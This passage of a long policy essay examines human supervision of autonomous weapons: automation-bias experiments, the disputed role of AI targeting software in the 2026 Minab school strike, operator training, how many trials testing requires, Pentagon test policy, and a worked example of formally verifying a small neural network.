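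The most effective change in 2003 was the Air Force's decision to take away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This had nothing to do with supervision skills, and the units did not fire again in that campaign. The decision protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for permission to fire, and Hawley considers it luck that no more missiles came.

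### Whether soldiers follow a machine's wrong advice

Most experiments on automation bias used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) also tested the public, but on a military task. Their participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could keep or change their first answer.

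People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust a weapon more without making them better at judging it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model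 to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. But the cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. By the researchers' count, both groups stuck with a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

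The result is encouraging for operator training, but it doesn't establish that military education made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against the civilians' 52%. The statistical model adjusts for this, but not for every other difference between the groups, and the civilians took the test three years before the cadets. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment didn't test whether they would notice a machine malfunctioning after an hour without incident.

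Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as wrongly trusting it. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training that only teaches operators to distrust the system could therefore replace one kind of unintended engagement with another.

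### People approving targets that software proposes

Approving each target can become a routine in which the reviewer adds nothing, even though having to act every time seems to prevent attention from fading. Reviewers have the same tendency to accept the machine's output, and they have less time for each target as the list grows.

In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender proposed as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. Kahn and colleagues also think the report of reviews lasting only seconds is probably wrong, and they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right about the commanders, the reviewers were applying a low standard set by their superiors, which is a different problem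 from automation bias.

In its 2026 war against Iran, the United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications, ranks targets and suggests which unit and weapon should strike them. People still decide what to strike, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, an army corps had earlier used Maven to match, with about 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

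The pace of the campaign is fairly well documented. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. But these are not review times, because many people can work in parallel:

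average review time per target = number of reviewers × time available ÷ number of targets

One person reviewing all of the first day's targets around the clock could have spent at most 86 seconds on each, while fifty people dividing the targets among them could have spent up to 72 minutes on each. Analysts had prepared many of the targets years before. The Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent approving a strike. Officials say that people review every target, but critics question how much the review achieves at this speed, and witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

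### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has named 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The US military has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but as of June it had not officially admitted harming civilians. A preliminary military assessment attributed the strike to the United States. The full investigation was still unpublished in October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would hold it back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Most of what is public about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

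Their accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had belonged to the base. Satellite images showed a separating wall by 2017 and a painted playground by 2018, but the targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who chose targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises.

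Accounts of the strike disagree about AI's role. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said in March that the site had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades. They said reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two, but had little reason to doubt it without comparing old and new images. Officials told the New York Times the same month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare writes that the preliminary assessment found the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he too considers AI's role in the strike unclear. The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven at the time, is also disputed. The Decoder credits the combined system with suggesting roughly 1,000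 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

Later accounts focus on how people used the software. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September, officials involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one contributing factor, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Erfan summarises that investigation under a headline that makes a stronger claim than the officials did. The officials said Maven had cut the time needed to prepare and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff expected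 it to flag inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software was to blame.

The best-supported explanation is that people left a wrong entry in a database and other people approved a strike based on it. The evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. AI may still have contributed if staff checked less because they assumed that Maven was checking, which would be an error of omission like those in Skitka's simulator. If CNN's sources are right, however, some officials received a warning and overrode it to save time, which more instruction about automation bias would not have prevented.

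Staffing may have mattered more than either. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm specialist reviewed the site. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This could catch another outdated entry, but it could also give busy reviewers another reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike.

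### What operator training would have to contain

Operators first need to know which objects the weapon's software confuses, in which conditions, and what each mode and order will make the weapon do. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003 did not have in mind what that order would make the weapon do. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system and when they need to look more closely, but the army ruled this out by telling them to trust it without question.

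Operators need to see the weapon fail, but they rarely will in real operations, so instructors have to stage failures. Suppose that a weapon makes one wrong attack in a thousand and that an operator supervises 200 attacks. The chance that the operator sees at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With a more reliable weapon, the chance is even lower.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested staged failures as a training method. They taught 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced the errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the experience did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

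Staged failures have to vary, or they become the rote drills that the army's inquiry criticised. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies in a simulator. The pilots handled them well when they came in the familiar form that instructors use, but were slower and less consistent when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2018) taught 20 pilots to deal with control problems, half with predictable exercises and half with unpredictable and varied ones. The second group coped better with a later surprise.

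Practice in halting the weapon should include every step from the operator's first doubt to confirmation that the weapon has stopped. The driving studies suggest that even one previous takeover makes the next one faster. Knight Capital's technicians had no procedure for halting their software, so they tried to repair it while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute.

Finally, operators need the authority to refuse or halt an attack without asking permission, and confidence that their commanders will support them. An operator who stops a weapon that was working properly may have let an enemy escape. If commanders punish that mistake but rarely notice when an operator should have stopped a weapon and didn't, operators will learn to let the weapon continue. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), another study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that people made fewer errors of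 both kinds when they knew they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Making people answer only for their speed would probably have a different effect.

Operator training does less to prevent errors of omission than errors of commission. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice from a computer, but no less likely to miss a problem it had failed to report. Two-person crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error. This is a problem for supervising autonomous weapons, because an operator watching for an unannounced failure is trying to avoid an error of omission.

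All this evidence comes from simulators, and mostly from civilians. Hawley warns that simulators prepare people least well for extreme situations, which are the ones where a person has to intervene. The studies also tested people soon after they learned the task, while an operator may need the skill a year later. A reasonable reading is that good operator training makes intervention faster and more likely, but that nobody has shown such intervention to be dependable.

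### Whether a short time to veto is control

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, argues in *Staying in the Loop* (2016) that a person with a few seconds to veto an attack does not control it. He distinguishes five levels of control. At the first and highest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, software suggests a list of targets and a person chooses from it. At the third, software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack. At the fourth, software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth, software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

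The argument against the fourth level draws on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Automatic thinking suppresses doubt, favours what a person already believes and ignores missing evidence. Deliberation can correct these faults, but it takes time and attention, and a short veto window allows only automatic thinking. Another objection is that the attack goes ahead if the operator hesitates, whereas the law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The crew in the Tornado case had about a minute to decide, and the classification on their screen looked like a threat to their own lives. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) extend the criticism to air defence in general, arguing that decades of automation have already left operators with very little part in individual decisions.

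Defenders of supervised weapons answer that armed forces have operated some of them, such as the Phalanx, for decades, and that better interfaces, staffing and drills can make supervision work. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that crews need a highly automated mode against a mass missile attack, when they would be overwhelmed if they insisted on approving every shot. He also points to organisations such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres, which pay constant attention to small signs of trouble and keep accidents rare in dangerous and unpredictable conditions. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) argues that an interface can be an effective means of control if it is easy to use and operators have learned to use it well, but that both become harder to achieve as weapons become more complex.

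The reply is convincing for some weapons. A Phalanx crew decides in advance when to switch the gun on, usually where almost anything approaching fast is a threat, so the crew exercises most of its control before the veto window opens. The examples from other fields are less convincing. Air traffic controllers direct aircraft all day, which keeps up their skills and their awareness of the situation, while the supervisor of an autonomous weapon mostly watches. Hawley writes that the Patriot units still did not meet the standard of organisations in those fields 14 years after the shootdowns.

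A drone searching for vehicles could give its operator much more time than a Phalanx does. If it circles for two minutes after finding a target and attacks only with the operator's approval, Sharkey's objection to the veto no longer applies, although the operator may still approve too readily. Approval also requires a working radio link and enough operators to judge each target within the two minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, which is a reason to give each operator few weapons and no other duties. But armed forces buy these weapons partly so that one person can run many of them. As in the earlier example of twenty munitions, reports can then arrive faster than one operator can judge them, however long each drone can circle.

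## What testing can show, and how many trials it takes

Premises 1 to 4 are claims about a weapon and its operators that people should check before battle, and premise 5 is that they have done so. Most of the evidence has to come from tests, and showing that a failure is rare takes far more tests than most people would guess.

### Built to specification or fit for purpose

Testing means running a system and recording what happens. Evaluation means judging the results, for example to decide whether the weapon is good enough to buy. Verification means checking whether the system meets its written specification, while validation means checking whether it meets the user's actual need, in conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange. These definitions broadly follow the glossary of the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems.

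A weapon can pass verification and fail validation if its specification omits something the weapon will encounter in use. Suppose a specification requires a recogniser to find 95% of armoured vehicles and to raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of cars and trucks, but does not mention combine harvesters. A recogniser that meets both figures may still mistake harvesters for armoured vehicles when a unit uses it on farmland.

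This gap is hard to close for a learned system because nobody can write down what a target looks like. The specification has to consist largely of scores on a set of images, and what those scores show depends on which images were chosen. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review for the US Air Force, describes deciding which requirements to test against as a fundamental and persistent problem.

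### From stored images to field trials

Testing starts with images held back from model training. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, divides the data into four sets. Developers fit the network to one set and use another to adjust settings such as the step size. They share a third with the testers to measure the finished network. The testers keep the fourth secret, because developers who see their score on a test can keep adjusting the network until the score rises, even if the network gets no better at anything else. This fourth set shares no images with the others and must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

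Next, the software flies simulated missions, which are cheap and endanger nobody, before it is tested on real hardware. Engineers often have to compress a network to fit it onto a drone's small computer, and the manual requires testers to consider that the compressed version may give different scores. Vibration, heat and a dirty lens can also change the network's input. The drone can fly over a test range without a warhead and record what it would have attacked.

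In field trials, ordinary soldiers operate the weapon while an opposing team tries to defeat it with netting, decoys and jammers. The opposing team should be free to choose its own tactics, because it will then try things the developers did not plan for, and unscripted events kept causing trouble in the Patriot's tests. A weapon that did well at the earlier stages may still do badly in field trials. CNAS, the think tank that published Scharre's report, warns that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations (CNAS 2025).

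Testing continues after the weapon enters service because, according to the guidebook, complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. The guidebook recommends collecting data from fielded systems and having specialist teams keep attacking them to find weaknesses. Data collection works best for weapons that return after use. A loitering munition destroys its own memory chip on impact, and if jamming has cut its link to the operators, they may never learn what it hit.

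### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of failing on each mission, and missions do not affect one another. The probability of completing one mission without a failure is 1 − *p*, so the probability of completing *n* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers want to rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher. By convention, they often accept a 5% risk of being fooled by luck, which is called 95% confidence. They therefore need enough trials that a weapon with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of getting through all of them:

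(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below a small value *p*, testers need about 3/*p* independent trials with no failures. If the weapon fails once, they can still reach the same confidence, but they need more trials, because a bad weapon could now pass with either no failures or one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
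|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A weapon that fails once per thousand missions would fail about ten times in three months if it were used as often as Ukraine used its Hornets.

A good weapon can also fail the test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, there is still a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. If one occurs, the testers have to run about 1,750 more trials. If the developers change the software to correct the fault, the testers strictly have to start again, because they are testing a new version.

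The number of trials needed depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a munition examines 1,000 harmless vehicles on each mission and should attack any of them on fewer than one mission in 1,000. Its false-alarm rate must then be below about one in a million vehicles, and showing this takes about 3 million vehicles without a false alarm. Stored images can provide that many trials more cheaply than flights can. But someone has to label the images correctly, and 3 million images contain much less information if they come from a few hundred videos.

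### Counting trials of the operator

The same arithmetic applies to testing people. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was expected to handle, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. These evaluations test premises 2 to 4.

To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than one failure in 20, testers need to stage 59 failures and have operators halt every one in time. They could do this in a day or two, but the result would be too favourable, because operators who see a failure every few minutes stay alert. People are far more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare, as in Wolfe's experiment.

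If one attack in a thousand is wrong, a test that keeps to this realistic rate needs about 59,000 supervised attacks to include 59 wrong ones. In a simulator that presents an attack every two minutes, fifty operators could supervise them all in about 39 hours each. This is expensive but feasible. The remaining problem is that the operators would know they were being tested.

### Three assumptions that war breaks

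The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they take place in the same conditions as actual use, and that the software stays the same.

Trials on the same range on the same day are not independent, because they share the light, the ground and the same few target vehicles. If the first ten flights succeed, the eleventh probably will too, and it adds little evidence. Statisticians often correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If testers run *n* trials in batches of *m*, and results in the same batch have a correlation of ρ, then

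effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Running 3,000 trials in daily batches of 100 gives about as much evidence as 275 independent trials, even if the correlation between results from the same day is only 0.1. By this rough estimate, a perfect record rules out failure rates above about 1 in 90, rather than above 1 in 1,000. Flying fewer missions a day at many different places would give better evidence for the same money.

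The assumption about conditions fails whenever there is a distribution shift, meaning that conditions in use differ from those in testing. Suppose a weapon always fails when it meets a harvester in a cloud of dust, and that one test mission in 10,000 includes such a meeting. There is a 74% chance that 2,995 trials will include none. During a real harvest, the weapon might meet dusty harvesters on one mission in 20, and it would then fail on at least that share of missions. An enemy who learned of the weakness could arrange similar conditions on every mission, so confidence calculated from random trials does not cover deliberate attempts to make the weapon fail.

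The assumption that the software stays unchanged conflicts with armies' wish to keep updating learned systems. If developers release a new version every month and each needs 2,995 trials, testers have to run about 36,000 a year. Unless testers can run more trials, more frequent updates leave fewer for each version. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". It also requires testing after changes to check that critical safety features have not got worse and to identify any new operating states (modes in which the weapon can run).

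Automated regression testing helps with part of this. A computer reruns all the old tests on the new version and reports any failures. If the old tests include buses, this can show that a correction for harvesters has brought back an old problem with buses, but it can't reveal a new confusion with fuel trucks if no test includes one.

The guidebook also recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers combine earlier evidence with new results. This is reasonable if an update changes only the route planner. After the recogniser is retrained, somebody has to judge how far the old evidence still applies, and there may be little to base that judgement on. A single retraining run changes a great many weights, and a higher average score can hide worse performance on one type of vehicle.

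### Failure rates too low to test

The classic argument about the limits of testing is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993). They considered software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

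They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to test a program, correct each fault as it appears, and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. This multiplies reliability only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can establish by experiment at such low failure rates. The earlier calculation with two recognisers also assumes independent failures.

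The argument applies to failure rates below about one in 10 million hours. Few people would demand a rate that low from a munition with one small warhead. Suppose a government accepts one unintended engagement per 100,000 flight hours. Showing this takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 drones flying ten hours a day could complete in 300 days. The argument is much stronger for weapons that could do great damage, such as Scharre's bomber or a fleet of thousands of drones that share a flaw, because a single failure could be a catastrophe. Other specialists have reached similar conclusions about software in general. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508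 also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which is that testing becomes manageable if software rarely has to respond and testers can run each response very quickly. If software received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months. Running a recogniser on stored or simulated images has some of this advantage.

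### What simulation adds

The guidebook lists factors that can vary on a mission, including cloud, wind, sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions, and estimates that a system could meet "billions to trillions" of combinations. Ten factors with ten values each already give 10 billion. No army can test all of these in flight, and even with a fast simulator, testers would need to select among them.

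Testers usually choose which combinations to test by using combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual names. For ten factors with ten values each, about 120 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from different factors, and about 1,300 can cover every set of three. If low sun and dust together cause a failure whatever the other factors are, the 120 tests will expose it. They may miss a failure that occurs only when a harvester is also present. Simulation is well suited to this kind of testing because testers can set the sun and dust exactly, and can rehearse situations too dangerous to stage with real people.

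But a million simulated missions without a failure provide little evidence about a cause of failure that the simulator's programmers left out. Testers have to look for that cause in live trials, and if it occurs once in 1,000 real missions, they need 2,995 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The guidebook therefore treats simulation as a complement to live tests, not a replacement.

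Testers check a simulator by using it to predict how the weapon will perform in chosen conditions, then flying the real weapon in those conditions and comparing the results. The guidebook advises comparing the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will recognise a tank at 900 metres on average, and nearly always between 800 and 1,000. In live trials the average is also about 900, but single results vary from 400 to 1,400. Testers who compared only the averages would find nothing wrong, although the simulator badly understates how often the drone recognises its target late, when the operator has little time left to stop it.

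When a weapon uses a trained neural network to recognise objects, the simulator needs a further check, because the network may respond to details of computer-generated images that people do not notice. Testers can photograph a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator and see whether the network gives both pictures similar scores. Similar scores validate the simulator only for scenes like those compared. Under the Department of Defense's rules, officials approve a simulation for a particular use, so a model that predicts flight paths well still needs separate approval for testing recognition.

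### Failures that depend on an untested combination

The F-22 case mentioned earlier shows that more trials won't reveal a fault if none of them includes the conditions that trigger it. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), an Air Force account, reports that F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan turned back on 11 February 2007 because of a fault in their navigation software. Engineers corrected the fault, and the aircraft reached Japan about a week later.

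The details are less certain than Scharre's version suggests. He writes of eight aircraft, but FlightGlobal counted twelve. When FlightGlobal asked about the international date line, the Air Force confirmed only a software problem involving navigation. The date-line explanation comes from Don Shepperd, a retired general, who told CNN that the navigation, communications and fuel systems crashed as the aircraft crossed the line. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that the cause was the jump in longitude there, from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, rather than the change of date.

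If that is right, the program may have stored western longitudes as negative numbers and subtracted one position from the next. When the aircraft crossed the 180th meridian, the program would then have calculated that it had moved almost 360 degrees in an instant. Flights over the continental United States would not have triggered the fault, however many there were, but one simulated crossing might have exposed it. The navigation, communications and fuel software could each have worked properly in separate tests.

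Engineers can look for such combinations by analysis before they begin flight tests. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a team lists the losses it wants to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, the team asks what would happen if the command never came, came when it should not, came at the wrong moment or lasted too long. The team then works out what could cause each dangerous case.

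The guidebook describes a team that did this in 2023 for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through the required safety reviews. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some of the issues concerned regaining control. The handover between the human and the software was sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make it safe might itself have been unsafe. The method doesn't produce a failure rate, and its results depend heavily on who is on the team. But it can identify a bad handover before it happens, so it usefully complements trials.

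### Why driverless cars are easier to test

Driverless cars provide the best evidence that extensive experience can establish the safety of a learned system. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 841 fewer injury crashes (82% fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Even after 270 million miles, the numbers for the most serious crashes are small. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (95% fewer), which implies about three instead of 58.

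A system with such a record could still mishandle an unusual situation that most people would handle correctly. For example, several of the cars might drive into a construction closure on a freeway. The crash record would still be valid, because the cars could make such mistakes and still be much safer than people on average. The company would probably learn within days what had happened, and could keep the whole fleet off freeways while it worked on the problem.

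Armies lack most of these advantages. Waymo's cars covered those miles in ordinary service, whereas most weapons stay in storage. Ukraine's drones fly in large numbers, but there are no police reports on their strikes, and the operators often can't see what a drone hit. Waymo can also compare its record with the crash rates of human drivers in the same areas, but nobody has an equally good count of how often soldiers attack the wrong target.

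Roads also change slowly, and nearly 90% of Waymo's reported miles come from Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, so last month's driving is a good guide to next month's. A front line, however, can move to a different landscape in a week. An enemy also has every reason to look for weaknesses that would make a weapon kill the wrong people, whereas other drivers do not usually look for fatal weaknesses in Waymo's cars.

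An army could get closer to Waymo's position by running the recogniser silently on drones that people fly. The software would record what it would have attacked, and analysts would compare this with what the pilots saw and did. The army could collect many thousands of realistic trials this way without letting the software attack anything. However, the trials would differ from later use because the enemy would not yet be reacting to the autonomous weapon and the pilots would choose where to fly.

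### What official guidance requires

The National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force's testing of AI had relied largely on "ad hoc" processes. Traditional weapons go through developmental testing, which helps engineers find and correct faults, and then operational testing, in which military users try the finished product in realistic conditions. The reviewers saw no clear line between these stages for machine-learning systems, because the product keeps changing. They called for testing throughout a system's life, instruments on fielded systems to record their performance, and a senior official with the authority to organise the testing.

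The department has since adopted much of this in its written policy. Besides requiring secret test data, the 2024 manual requires programmes to set criteria for retesting after fielding. Testers must help detect when incoming data drift from the data used in development, and support a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. But the manual as issued excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced methods until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. The manual's procedures would therefore not cover manoeuvres that a drone learned this way, although the directive's general requirement for rigorous testing would still apply.

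The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers more methods but only recommends them. Its companion volume on AI is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). In February 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, issued a binding manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). The manual covers resistance to hacking, which matters for any weapon that must respond to a halt order, but it is not specific to learned systems.

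These rules are now under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation", and raised the danger to US troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), whose staff Hegseth cut in 2025, promises in its *2025 Annual Report* to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

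Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes this quickly. Automation, better simulators and data sharing between developers and testers can also make testing faster without making it worse, as long as testers don't run only 300 trials when they need 3,000 to support a claim.

### Testing for a narrow use

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a weapon doesn't need to work everywhere. Suppose a navy wants an underwater weapon to attack large vessels in one strait, which it has closed to civilian shipping for two weeks. Few kinds of vessel pass through, and the navy can record the sounds of the strait beforehand and run its trials there. Because no civilians should be present and each weapon can attack only once, the navy might accept a failure rate of 1 in 100, which takes 299 trials without a failure to show. Those trials would also be much closer to actual use than trials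 of a drone meant for any farmland in any season.

This is a good reply, and it fits the record of weapons such as the Phalanx. Narrowing the use leaves fewer combinations to test. It also reduces the harm a failure does, so a higher failure rate may be acceptable.

This approach works only if the weapon's use stays narrow. The Patriot also had a limited task, but in 2003 it operated among many friendly aircraft. Soldiers also find new uses for the weapons they have. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. People could judge each time whether that new use was sensible. But if a commander sends the underwater weapon into a busier strait, it will still attack whatever sounds like a large vessel, and the 299 trials will provide almost no evidence about how it responds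 to ferries. The navy would need to build in a limit that prevents the weapon from operating outside the original strait, and test that limit too.

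## Mathematical proof about neural networks

The navy in the last example could test the limit that keeps its underwater weapon inside the strait, but its engineers might also be able to prove that the limit always works. This kind of mathematical proof, called formal verification, shows that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries.

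A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Its user supplies a network with fixed weights, a condition *P* that describes the range of inputs, and a condition *Q* that the output should meet. If *f* is the network, the verifier tries to show that

*Q*(*f*(*x*)) is true for every *x* for which *P*(*x*) is true

A verification program may prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, or it may find a counterexample, which is an input in that range for which the property fails. It may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

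Verifiers can now prove some narrow properties of a neural network with 138 million weights, but these leave out much of what matters most for a weapon. In its 2016 paper on accidents, UNIDIR wrote that it was "not possible to produce formal proofs" of how machine learning systems behave. This was fair for networks large enough to be useful, but too strong as a general statement, because Pulina and Tacchella had published a method for small networks in 2010. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that their method could handle at most 20 hidden units (the units between input and output). *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set out five challenges that researchers would have to overcome to build provably correct AI.

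### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many networks are built from units that calculate max(0, *z*). Such a unit, called a ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. This network has two of them:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = 1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ could be the brightness of two pixels, and *y* could be a score for how alike they are. Suppose the developers want to prove that *y* is above 0.7 whenever both inputs are between 0.4 and 0.6. They can't test every pair of inputs, because there are infinitely many.

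The simplest method is to work out the smallest and largest value each unit can take. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting the largest value of each from 1 shows that *y* is at least 0.6.

This bound is sound, meaning *y* can never fall below it, but it is loose, because *y* never gets that low. For *y* to be 0.6, *h*₁ and *h*₂ would both have to be 0.2, which would require *x*₁ to be both larger and smaller than *x*₂. A bound of 0.6 is too low to prove that *y* stays above 0.7, but it doesn't disprove this either.

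Splitting the problem into two cases solves it:

- If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 0.2, so *y* is at least 0.8.
- If *x*₁ is at most *x*₂, then *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 0.2, so *y* is again at least 0.8.

Every pair of inputs falls under one of these cases, so *y* is always at least 0.8, which proves the property. If the developers had required *y* to stay above 0.85, the inputs 0.6 and 0.4 would have been a counterexample, because they give exactly 0.8.

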